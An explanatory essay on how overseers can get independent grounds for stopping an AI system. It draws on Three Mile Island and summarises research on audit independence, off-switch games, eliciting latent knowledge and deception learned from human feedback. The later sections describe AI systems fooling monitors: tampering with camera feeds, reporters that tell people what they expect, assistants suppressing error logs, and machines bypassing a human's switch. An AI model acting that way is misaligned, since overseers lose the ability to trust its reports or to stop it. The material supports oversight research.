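# Independent information for people who must decide whether to stop an AI system

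## What counts as independent grounds for a stop

Independent grounds for a stop are evidence, for or against halting an AI system, that would still hold if the decision-maker disregarded everything the system had reported about itself. The decision-maker may be, for example, an operator, the board of the company that built the system, or a regulator with authority over its use. They need good information to decide well, but much of what they know may come from the system itself or the company behind it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of interruption and injunctions for AI agents, points out that whoever is best placed to evaluate a system also has legal, financial and reputational interests in keeping it running.

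Even before AI, people who ran reactors and chemical plants had to judge machines they could not see into. One reactor accident shows how operators can be fully able to stop a failure but not know that it is happening.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

At 36 seconds past four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped working at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to let steam and water out, as it should have. Within seconds the control rods dropped and the nuclear reaction ended, but the fuel kept giving off heat, so the core still needed cooling water. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough that the valve should have closed, but it stuck open and water kept draining away.

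When a relief valve stuck open during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators looked at a light on the control panel and concluded that the valve had closed. The plant had added the light after a relief valve stuck open there a year earlier. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed.

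Several other instruments pointed to a leak instead. The valve's drain pipe reached 285°F, and under one of the plant's emergency procedures 200°F indicated an open valve. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, where the escaping coolant was collecting. Temperature and pressure inside the building rose. The coolant's pressure kept falling while its temperature held steady, which the Commission judged should have alerted the crew to a leak.

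The operators explained some of this away and did not connect the rest. They testified that the drain pipe always ran hot because one valve or another leaked slightly. One gauge also seemed to support the light, because it showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the circuit's pressure. Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank, but the operators, trained to avoid overfilling the system, read the gauge as a sign of too much water and cut the emergency supply from about 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100.

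The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until somebody shut a backup valve in the same line at 6:22. By then the water had dropped below the top of the core. The Commission thought that if the operators had realised earlier that the relief valve was open and had closed the backup valve, the accident would have been little more than a minor inconvenience to the utility.

IChemE's *Three Mile Island Incident Summary*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists the missing valve position indicator among the root causes and notes that a command to close is not an adequate proxy for a closed valve. The remedy was to measure the valve itself. NRC's *Task II.D*, part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's programme of changes after the accident, required plants to show valve position in the control room. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, tested one way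 to do this, using microphone-like sensors fixed to the outside of the valve or to nearby pipework to pick up the noise of escaping steam. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position*, which describes the tests, reports that the noise was a hundred to a thousand times greater with a valve open than with it shut. Such a sensor can still be wrong, but its reading does not depend on the command sent to the valve.

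### Authority, means and grounds

The operators had the authority to shut the backup valve, and the valve worked as soon as someone used it. But they lacked grounds for shutting it, a reason to think that anything needed to be shut.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI companies. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should be done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes a template with separate entries for the overseer's authority and the signals that reach the overseer. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) goes further and calls the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight.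 This seems right, because an overseer who cannot detect a failure will not know to use their authority.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell who at an AI developer has the authority to stop a system. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) built a model of a generic developer from published safety frameworks and enacted law. They looked for gaps and found no named holder in the public record for the power to pause, restrict or reroute AI work. They do not claim that no one holds this power, since a firm may have a holder it has not disclosed.

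The *overseer* is the person or body with the recognised power to halt the system. That power is called *stop authority*, and it is separate from the switch and from the reasons for using it. A *self-report* is any account of a system's state or conduct that the system produces. A language model's self-reports include its messages, its summaries of its work and its chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning text it writes before an answer or action. The light at Three Mile Island was close to a pure self-report because it displayed the control system's own command.

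A *channel* is the whole route by which information reaches the overseer, from the first measurement to the page or screen the overseer reads. It can fail at any point. In the control room, over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the panel. The printer that logged alarms fell far behind events and at one point jammed. A longer channel, which should have carried warnings from one plant to others, had already failed. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and the operators there had made the same mistake with the emergency water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer and an official at the regulator each put the danger on record, but neither organization passed the lesson on to the utilities.

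An *independent channel* can give the overseer information that is missing from the system's self-report, and neither the system nor its maker can control what it shows. The second condition matters more for AI than it did for the reactor, where no one was trying to make the drain pipe appear cool. An overseer without an independent channel has only information that the machine also has. Researchers have formally defined this condition in models of the off-switch.

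Grounds for a stop also have to be available while stopping can still do some good. The plant happened to have a data recorder left over from its start-up. It preserved a great deal of information about the accident, which helped investigators afterwards.

### Who employs the checker, and where the data come from

People usually call a check independent for one of two reasons. The first is that the checker works for and is paid by someone other than the party under scrutiny, which is independence of organisation. The second is that the checker's data originated outside that party, which is independence of information. A check can have one kind without the other, and Three Mile Island had an example of each.

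The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was a separate federal body with power over the plant's licence, but it first learned of the emergency from the utility's telephone call, when its regional office opened at 7:45 on the morning of the accident. The operators worked for the utility, but the thermometer on the drain pipe gave them information that did not depend on the signal controlling the light.

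Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, turn this distinction into a grading scheme for audits of AI agents. They score who controls the auditor from 0, for a system or team that reviews itself, to 3, for an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. They score the evidence separately, by asking who could have altered it without anyone noticing:

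| Grade | What the auditor relies on | Who could still falsify it undetected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent's own narrative | The agent, the operator or the provider |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records, with an outside witness to the log | The provider, by fabricating an entry before signing it |
| 3 | Records from hardware that certifies which code produced them | Someone who compromises that hardware |

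A third score covers the components that the auditor and the audited system share. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, so an auditor with a regulator's full backing who relies on the agent's own narrative gets a 0. That is harsh, and Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that the rule compares labels from three separate scales, so dividing one scale more finely would change the grades even if the audit stayed the same. The rule's reasoning is sounder than the number it produces, because someone who wants an undeserved clean opinion needs to corrupt only one of the three.

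A record can also be tamper-proof and still mislead. The light at Three Mile Island, which nobody falsified, accurately recorded the wrong thing. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a modern example from a firm that monitors public web pages. Of 298 pages whose content had changed between two observations, 294 had exactly the same length as before, so a check on length would have missed nearly all of the changes, however securely the firm stored the result. They therefore ask that every important record state its scope: whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out.

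Organisational independence is the easier kind to promise, and AI companies have promised it unevenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers. Seven got 0% for involving internal audit, and the best, Microsoft, got 50%. Some scores were higher for commitments to outside reviews of compliance, with 90% for the Emirati company G42 and 75% for Anthropic. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company could earn full marks on both counts even if its auditors read only what the company gave them.

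### How much evidence is enough

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a probability *p* that the system has a serious fault. Letting a faulty system run does harm *H*. Stopping a sound one costs *C*, in lost service, revenue or trust. The expected loss from running on is *p* × *H*, and the expected loss from stopping is (1 − *p*) × *C*. So the overseer should stop when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

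which is the same as stopping when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If the harm would be ten times the cost of a needless stop, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

The rule leaves out the losses from halting a system that really is faulty; counting them raises the threshold from 9% to 10%. It also assumes that the stop comes in time to prevent all of the harm. If half the harm has already happened, *H* falls from 10 to 5 and the threshold rises to about 17%. Late evidence therefore has to be stronger to justify a stop, because the stop prevents less harm.

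Evidence affects the decision by changing *p*. How much a report changes *p* depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the report if the system is faulty divided by its probability if the system is sound. Multiplying the prior odds of a fault by this ratio gives the new odds, so a report with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 5% chance of being faulty. It reports "all clear", but it was equally likely to do so whether faulty or sound, so the chance of a fault stays at 5%. The overseer then commissions an inspection that catches 80% of faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound systems. Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. The inspection raises an alarm on 40 of the faulty ones and 95 of the sound ones, so after an alarm the chance of a fault is 40 in 135, or about 30%. Among the 865 systems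 with no alarm, 10 are faulty, or about 1%.

With harm at 10 and the cost of a needless stop at 1, the choices come out like this:

| What the overseer learns | Chance of a fault | Expected loss if it runs on | Expected loss if it stops | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the system's "all clear" | 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 | Run |
| The inspection raises an alarm | about 30% | 2.96 | 0.70 | Stop |
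| The inspection raises no alarm | about 1% | 0.12 | 0.99 | Run |

Most alarms in this example are false, but stopping on an alarm is still right. The inspection also reduces the total harm. Without it, the overseer lets all 1,000 systems run, and the 50 faulty ones do 500 units of harm. With it, the total is 195 units, 95 from needless stops and 100 from the 10 missed faults.

The inspection affects the decision only within a range. If the harm is less than about 2.4 times the loss from a needless stop, even an alarm does not justify stopping. If it is more than about 85 times that loss, the remaining 1% risk is still too high, and the overseer should stop whatever the inspection finds. Between those limits, the overseer should stop only if the inspection raises an alarm. With a prior of 5%, an overseer who has only the system's "all clear" should always stop if the harm exceeds 19 times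 the loss and never stop if it is lower. Without independent grounds, the decision is therefore fixed in advance, whatever the system reports.

The same arithmetic applies to the control room. The light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, which happens whether or not the valve closes, so as evidence about a stuck valve it had a likelihood ratio of 1. The drain pipe's temperature was a better source of evidence, but it had become less informative over time. One emergency procedure called for closing the backup valve when the pipe reached 130°F, but the shift supervisor had seen readings of about 198°F in the logs before the accident. An alarm that sounds on ordinary days also has a ratio close to 1, however independent its source. The 285°F reading was stronger evidence, but by then the crew had grown used to discounting the pipe.

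### When two checks miss the same fault

An overseer who distrusts one check can add another. How much the second one helps depends on whether the two tend to fail together.

Suppose each of two checks misses 20% of faults. If the misses are independent, 4% of faults (20% of 20%) get past both checks. Now suppose half of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a faulty data feed that both rely on. Out of 1,000 faults, each check misses 200, and the common cause makes both miss the same 100. Each check's other 100 misses are for reasons of its own and fall among the remaining 900 faults, a rate of one in nine, so about 11 of those faults get past both. In total, about 111 faults, or 11%, get past both checks, nearly three times the figure for independent checks.

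Reliability engineers call the share of misses that come from a common cause the beta factor, and Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to AI audits. Here it is one half. Adding checks with the same common cause helps little. A third check reduces the missed faults from 111 to about 101, and no number of further checks of this kind brings them below 100. A second check with no cause in common with the first would have left 40. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the real minimum may be lower than 100, because their model assumes that a common cause always makes every such check miss the fault.

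The mistake also affects the stopping rule. Suppose the prior is 5%, as before, and two inspections each miss 20% of faults and raise false alarms on 10% of sound systems, with the false alarms independent. After two clean results, an overseer who assumes that the misses are independent too will put the chance of a fault at 0.26%. If the inspections have half their misses in common, the chance is actually 0.72%.

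The more safeguards a system has, the further off an estimate of the chance that they all fail can be if it misjudges how independent they are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time. Where real techniques fall between these extremes is mostly unknown. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded, on theoretical grounds, that many of the failures are shared.

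Having different people build each check reduces shared failures less than one might expect. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson examined 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Later theorists suggested a plausible reason, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Safety engineers still expect low beta factors, roughly 0.005 to 0.05, for deliberately diverse electronics. Those values are about a tenth or less of what Ghanem and Al-Bander infer for language models from several vendors.

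Common causes can matter even more than organisational independence. In the same authors' model, an outside firm that audits an agent with an AI model from the agent's own family reports on average 29% of the faults that the agent missed. An internal team with different tools and tamper-proof records reports 56%, even though they assume that it reports only 60% of what it finds. They chose the parameters rather than measuring them, so the ranking deserves more attention than the percentages.

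People can also share failures. The four men in the control room at Three Mile Island had similar training, including the lesson about overfilling, and for two hours they were effectively one check. Shortly after six o'clock, Leland Rogers, the reactor manufacturer's representative at the plant, joined a conference call and asked whether anyone had shut the backup valve. A superintendent sent someone to find out and was told it was shut. The Commission could not establish whether Rogers's question had led someone to close it. One operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but on another occasion he testified that he and his colleagues had closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do.

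## The off-switch game when the human sees less than the machine

The backup valve at Three Mile Island did no good until someone had a reason to close it. Two mathematical models of an AI system's off-switch likewise show, in numbers, how the value of being able to stop a machine depends on what the person with that power knows.

### The original game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason to leave its off-switch working. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable the switch, because it cannot reach the goal once switched off. The paper instead considers a machine that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is.

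The machine has one possible action and moves first. It can take the action at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or tell the human what it proposes and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The machine knows these odds but not which value is true. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human knows whether the action is good, she will allow it when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The machine therefore gains 4 on average by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

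Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the human always makes the choice that is best for her, waiting is never worse than the machine's other moves, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare the result to the theorem in decision theory that free information never has a negative expected value. The human's decision is useful to the machine because it depends on whether the action is good. The machine would have no reason to wait if the switch went off at random. With a 50% chance of a random shutdown, waiting would be worth only 1.

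The human can make some mistakes without changing the result. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, waiting for her is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the 2 from bypassing her as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If she is wrong more often than that, the machine does better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off-switch.

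A machine that is less confident than its evidence warrants is less useful, so designers should not make machines as unsure as possible just to ensure that they always wait. In the paper's simulations, the loss grew as the machine had more actions to choose from.

### A human who knows no more than the machine

Suppose the human knows only the same odds as the machine. When the machine waits, she works out that the action is worth 2 on average and lets it go ahead, so waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. The switch works, the human is rational and the machine is willing to let her stop it, but the switch adds nothing because she never has a reason to use it.

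Partial information gives a value in between. Suppose her inspection, like the one in the previous section, catches 80% of bad actions and raises a false alarm on 10% of good ones. If she stops the machine whenever there is an alarm, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.6.

| What the human knows | Machine acts at once | Machine waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the action is good or bad | 2 | 6 |
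| The result of the inspection | 2 | 4.6 |
| Only the odds, like the machine | 2 | 2 |

Her information also gives the machine its reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, the machine can learn what the action is worth only from the human. If it could find out another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how machines weigh the downsides of human override, concludes that deference depends on both the machine's uncertainty and where the information is.

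### When each side sees something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the machine knows, plus her own preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Chance picks a state of the world, *S*. The human receives one observation of it, *O*ᴴ, and the machine receives another, *O*ᴬ (A stands for "assistant"). The moves are the same as before. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. The state can include the human's preferences, and she may be the only one who observes them.

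Garber and colleagues look for optimal play, the pair of plans, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff. A plan specifies what a player does after each possible observation.

A player has *redundant observations* if they add nothing to what the other player has observed. The machine's observations are redundant if someone who knew what the human had seen would learn nothing more about the state from what the machine had seen. In symbols:

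*O*ᴬ ⊥ *S* | *O*ᴴ

This means that, given the human's observation, the machine's observation is independent of the state. Information flows along the chain *S* → *O*ᴴ → *O*ᴬ, so the machine has at best a copy of what the human saw, possibly a noisy one. The definition for the human is the same with H and A exchanged.

Proposition 4.3 shows that if the machine's observations are redundant, as in the original game, there is an optimal pair of plans in which the machine always waits, and if the human's observations are redundant, there is one in which the machine never waits. Either way, the player who knows more can decide alone, because the other has no information that could correct a mistake. This holds even if neither player knows the full state.

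An overseer who has only the system's self-report is in the second case. Her information follows the chain *S* → *O*ᴬ → *O*ᴴ, and if the machine shares her goal, removing her does not make the decision worse. Real overseers are rarely in so weak a position, because they have information about their own preferences that the machine lacks. This helps them decide whether to delete a file, but it doesn't help them determine whether a valve is stuck.

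A channel is redundant if it adds nothing to the machine's self-report. Who controls the channel does not matter in this game, because the machine has the same payoff as the human and gains nothing by misleading her.

### The File Deletion Game

Most real cases fall between the two extremes, with each side knowing something that the other does not. Garber and colleagues' main example is about deleting files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine has obtained some code for the job. It is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the machine knows which. Not running the code pays 0, and running it pays:

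| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the human must decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0, the average payoff from running the code is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The overall expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

In the optimal pair of plans, the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human answers as before. The code now runs in three of the four cases, for an expected payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which has a payoff of 3. The human would have refused to run it because she could not rule out a crash.

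A machine that made every decision alone would earn only 1/2, so the human's knowledge is still valuable. But half the time it is best for the machine to bypass her, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

### Better information can mean less deference

One might expect the machine to wait more often if the human knew more. Proposition 4.9 shows that the opposite can happen. In the example that proves it, there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code, and all six combinations are equally likely:

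| | Type A code | Type B code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version number. She refuses if it is a 1, because running the code would then lose 3/4 on average, and agrees if it is a 2. The machine does best by waiting with both types of code, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

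If she can see the whole version number, then in the optimal pair she agrees on versions 1.1 and 2.0 and refuses on 1.0. These answers are always right for type B code. For type A code they are wrong on both older versions, because she turns down a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and accepts a loss of 2 on version 1.1. So the machine runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B. The expected payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. If the machine had kept waiting every time, her better information would have raised the payoff only to 7/6.

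Garber and colleagues show in Theorem 4.7 that giving either player better information never lowers the expected payoff in optimal play, but it can make the machine wait for the human more often or less often. In another of their examples, a bug-fixing assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs waits two-thirds of the time. A version that cannot distinguish "some" from "many" waits only one-third of the time, and the payoff is lower. How often a system asks for permission is therefore a poor measure of how well people are overseeing it.

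Garber and colleagues argue that it can matter that the machine waits less even if the payoff goes up, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people want. A machine that avoids the switch to raise the payoff may then be doing something people would object to. Garber and colleagues leave open whether examples like these are common in the real world.

### A human who ignores what a request reveals

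In optimal play the human takes account of the fact that the machine has asked. In the File Deletion Game, for instance, a request tells her that the code is modern. Proposition 6.3(b) shows what can go wrong if she ignores this and relies only on her own observation. The human observes the row of this table and the machine observes the column, with all six cases again equally likely:

| | Machine sees A | Machine sees B |
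| --- | --- | --- |
| Situation 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Situation 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose she can tell only whether she is in situation 3. If she is not, the action is worth 1/4 on average, so she agrees to it. The machine can predict this, so it waits when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B. The expected payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

Suppose instead that she can tell all three situations apart. In situation 2 the action is worth −1/2 on average, so she now refuses. The machine's best policy is to wait every time, and the action goes ahead only in situation 1, so the expected payoff is (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. With the extra information, she refuses the most valuable case in the table. A human who understood that the machine asked only when it saw A would have agreed in situation 2 and kept the payoff at 1/2.

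This matters because people may well behave like the less sophisticated human. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who cannot coordinate beforehand take only one or two steps of reasoning about each other. They also prove that optimal plans are hard to compute in general, while the plan of a human who ignores the machine's choices is easy to compute. A machine that shared such a human's goal could even have a reason to prefer that she saw less.

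*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse where the same mistake allows a serious harm. A robot is about to make a fast retrieval from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, but the floor operator cannot see this. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects an average value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

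The operator would approve the retrieval even if the robot asked, because she does not treat a request as a sign of danger. Asking would lower the result by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, with an expected result of −840. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it. For an operator with these preferences, the average over safe and hazardous days would be 271 instead of 49.

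Tong's robot can only act or ask. If it could also switch itself off, as in Garber and colleagues' game, it could avoid the accident without the operator. Tong also shows that over repeated rounds the operator can learn, either from the accidents or from requests that come only when there is danger.

### The case for relying on the machine's reports

Garber and colleagues' model also contains the best argument for relying on self-reports. Suppose the machine can send the human a message before either moves, with enough possible messages to describe everything it might have observed. Then there is an optimal pair of plans in which the machine always waits (Corollary 5.6). Once the machine has passed on its observation, the human knows everything it knows, and Proposition 4.3 applies.

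In the File Deletion Game, the machine needs to send only one word, "legacy" or "modern". The human then runs legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, and refuses the other two combinations. The expected payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is better than 7/4, and the machine defers every time. In the three-version game, a full report from the machine raises the payoff from 4/3 to 5/3. The corollary also implies that if the human can tell the machine everything she has observed, the machine never needs to wait.

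So the fact that a report came from the system is not enough reason to dismiss it. If the machine shares the overseer's goal and tells her everything it has observed, she does not need an independent channel to get that information. The corollary does not cover a machine whose goal differs from hers, which may have a reason to mislead her.

The machine also has to be able to pass on everything. When it can report only part, allowing it one more message can take it from always waiting to almost never waiting, according to Proposition 5.7. Garber and colleagues' example does not quite prove this, because a plan in which the machine always waits earns just as much. A small increase in one of the payoffs breaks the tie in the direction they claim.

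Even a complete and honest report covers only what the machine has observed. If the machine has no sensor on the valve, as at Three Mile Island, it cannot tell the overseer that the valve is stuck, even if it shares her goal and tells her everything it knows. She needs information that comes directly from the valve.

### What the models assume, and later work

Garber and colleagues assume that the players share the same payoff and play only one round, that asking the human does not itself reduce that payoff, and that she is rational. Other researchers have dropped each of these assumptions, though usually not all at once.

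Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results of the original game require that asking the human not reduce the payoff. When asking does reduce it, the less she knows, the smaller the reduction needed to justify bypassing her. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, waiting for a fully informed human gains 4, so the machine should still wait if asking reduces the payoff by less than 4. If she has only the inspection, the limit is 2.6. If she knows only the odds, any reduction makes it better to bypass her.

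The machine also has to be right about the human. *The Veto Variable* cites Carey's result that a machine with mistaken beliefs about the human's rationality or values can resist correction even though it was designed not to. In the same example, if the machine wrongly assumes that she answers incorrectly half the time, it will value waiting at 1 and act at once, even though she never makes a mistake.

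*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extended the model to many steps. At each step the machine chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. Asking and overseeing can each carry a penalty. The players' rewards may differ, but whenever one player changes plan, that player's expected reward must change by the same amount as a single quantity shared by both. If this holds and asking is a burden for the machine, any increase in acting alone that benefits the machine leaves the human no worse off.

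Overman and Bayati also trained two language models to play the two roles in simulated tasks with software tools, and safety violations fell. Their guarantee depends on a designer setting the rewards correctly. Tong points out that the guarantee also comes from a model in which both players have full information, so it does not cover the case of a human who sees less than the machine.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the shared payoff with a ranked list of goals for the machine. Deferring to the human comes first, followed by keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Because deference comes first, the machine waits for the human regardless of what either has observed, so the effect in Proposition 4.9 disappears. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps and to goals that the machine has learned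 with small errors, but in those cases it only limits the probability of failure.

Making the machine wait does not give the human more information. Nayebi proves that a machine can defer perfectly and still do harm on average. Nayebi's truthfulness goal helps only partly. It requires every message to be true but does not require the machine to report everything, so a machine that sends no messages meets the goal.

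To show that humans benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer will stop any action that looks worse than switching off, given what she can see. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, an overseer who knows only the odds meets that assumption but still lets every harmful action through.

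## Reports from a system that gains by continuing

The off-switch models showed that an overseer can rely on a machine's reports if it shares her goal and tells her everything it has observed. But a system may score higher on its own objective, or earn more for its maker, by continuing to run. It then has a reason to report that all is well whether or not that is true, and the overseer has to decide how much to trust that report.

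### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a thought experiment in which a diamond is kept in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the vault through a camera, but she cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates it for her. For each possible sequence of actions, a trained model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. A second model, trained on human judgments, scores how good each forecast looks, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast scores highest.

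Some sequences score well because they keep the thief out. Others would score just as well because they leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or feed the camera a false picture. The score depends only on the picture, so it is the same whether the diamond is safe or only looks safe. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because the search picks the sequence whose picture looks best.

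The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not forecast what the camera will show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They want to train an extra component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

Training could produce two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

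| What has happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond is safe and the camera shows it | Safe | Safe |
| The diamond is gone and the tampering is obvious | Gone | Gone |
| The diamond is gone and no person could detect the tampering | Gone | Safe |

People can confidently label only the first two rows, so training uses cases like those, where the two reporters give identical answers. If the people labeling the videos sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the other reporter because it copies those mistakes.

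### More cameras and better labels

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras, perhaps including some that watch the others, but they do not want to rely on this. It may fail against a system that can make sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

Even if the cameras would rarely all fail together by chance, a system that searches for plans that look good on every camera is searching for the cases in which they do. The extra cameras make plans that fool them all harder to find, which may be enough against a weak planner.

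Better labels help in a similar way. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the videos truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would mislabel these videos. A reporter that matches the best possible human reasoning would label them correctly, but it would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants might teach people such facts, but this could take far more computing power than training the vault's system did. People could also try to adopt the predictor's model of the world, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

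Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples do not show that the methods they reject would usually fail. They conclude that better data alone cannot guarantee a direct translator, and that something else in training must favour one.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from its contest for proposed solutions, include a proposal to reward reporters whose answers differ between two situations with the same camera picture, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator would not earn this reward, because it gives the same answer in both. But a reporter could earn it by changing its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

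### What researchers had proved by 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge or clearly understanding why it is hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the difficulty by proving a limit on what feedback can achieve, but it offers no solution.

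An answer can be called truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the system believes is most probable. If a system is capable and informed enough, its honest answers will also be truthful. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem a good way to train for honesty.

The proofs concern systems that perform as well as possible on the training objective. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every such system gives the answers the evaluator would accept. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that gives the answers the evaluator would accept. For example, a model trained on an engineer's correct verdicts about computer code might learn to judge whether the code works or to predict the engineer's verdict. These two approaches give different answers only on code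 that would fool the engineer.

The second result shows only that the failure is possible, not how likely it is. It also applies only to training that is indifferent between systems that perform equally well. It does not rule out a method that chooses between them using evidence from inside the model, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a direction for experiments. Researchers had already developed tools that try to read a language model's beliefs from its internal activity, and tests for whether a model has tampered with measurements. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be honest by design, but Friedl and colleagues say their own results also apply to such systems.

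Even a fully honest system could give the overseer too little information. If it puts the chance of a fault at 30%, its honest answer to "Is there a fault?" is no, because it believes there probably isn't one. A 30% chance may be high enough to justify a stop, so the overseer needs to ask for the probability.

### Training people's approval into a system

Many language models learn from human feedback. People compare examples of a model's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they prefer more likely. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when those people see only part of what the model did.

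In one example, an assistant installs software while a human reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. The human can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it. If she thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, training teaches the assistant to suppress errors, but if she is suspicious enough, the assistant no longer benefits from suppressing them.

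Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the human tends to assume that an empty log means the assistant skipped the job. The assistant then learns to prove it did the work by printing long logs that she would rather not read.

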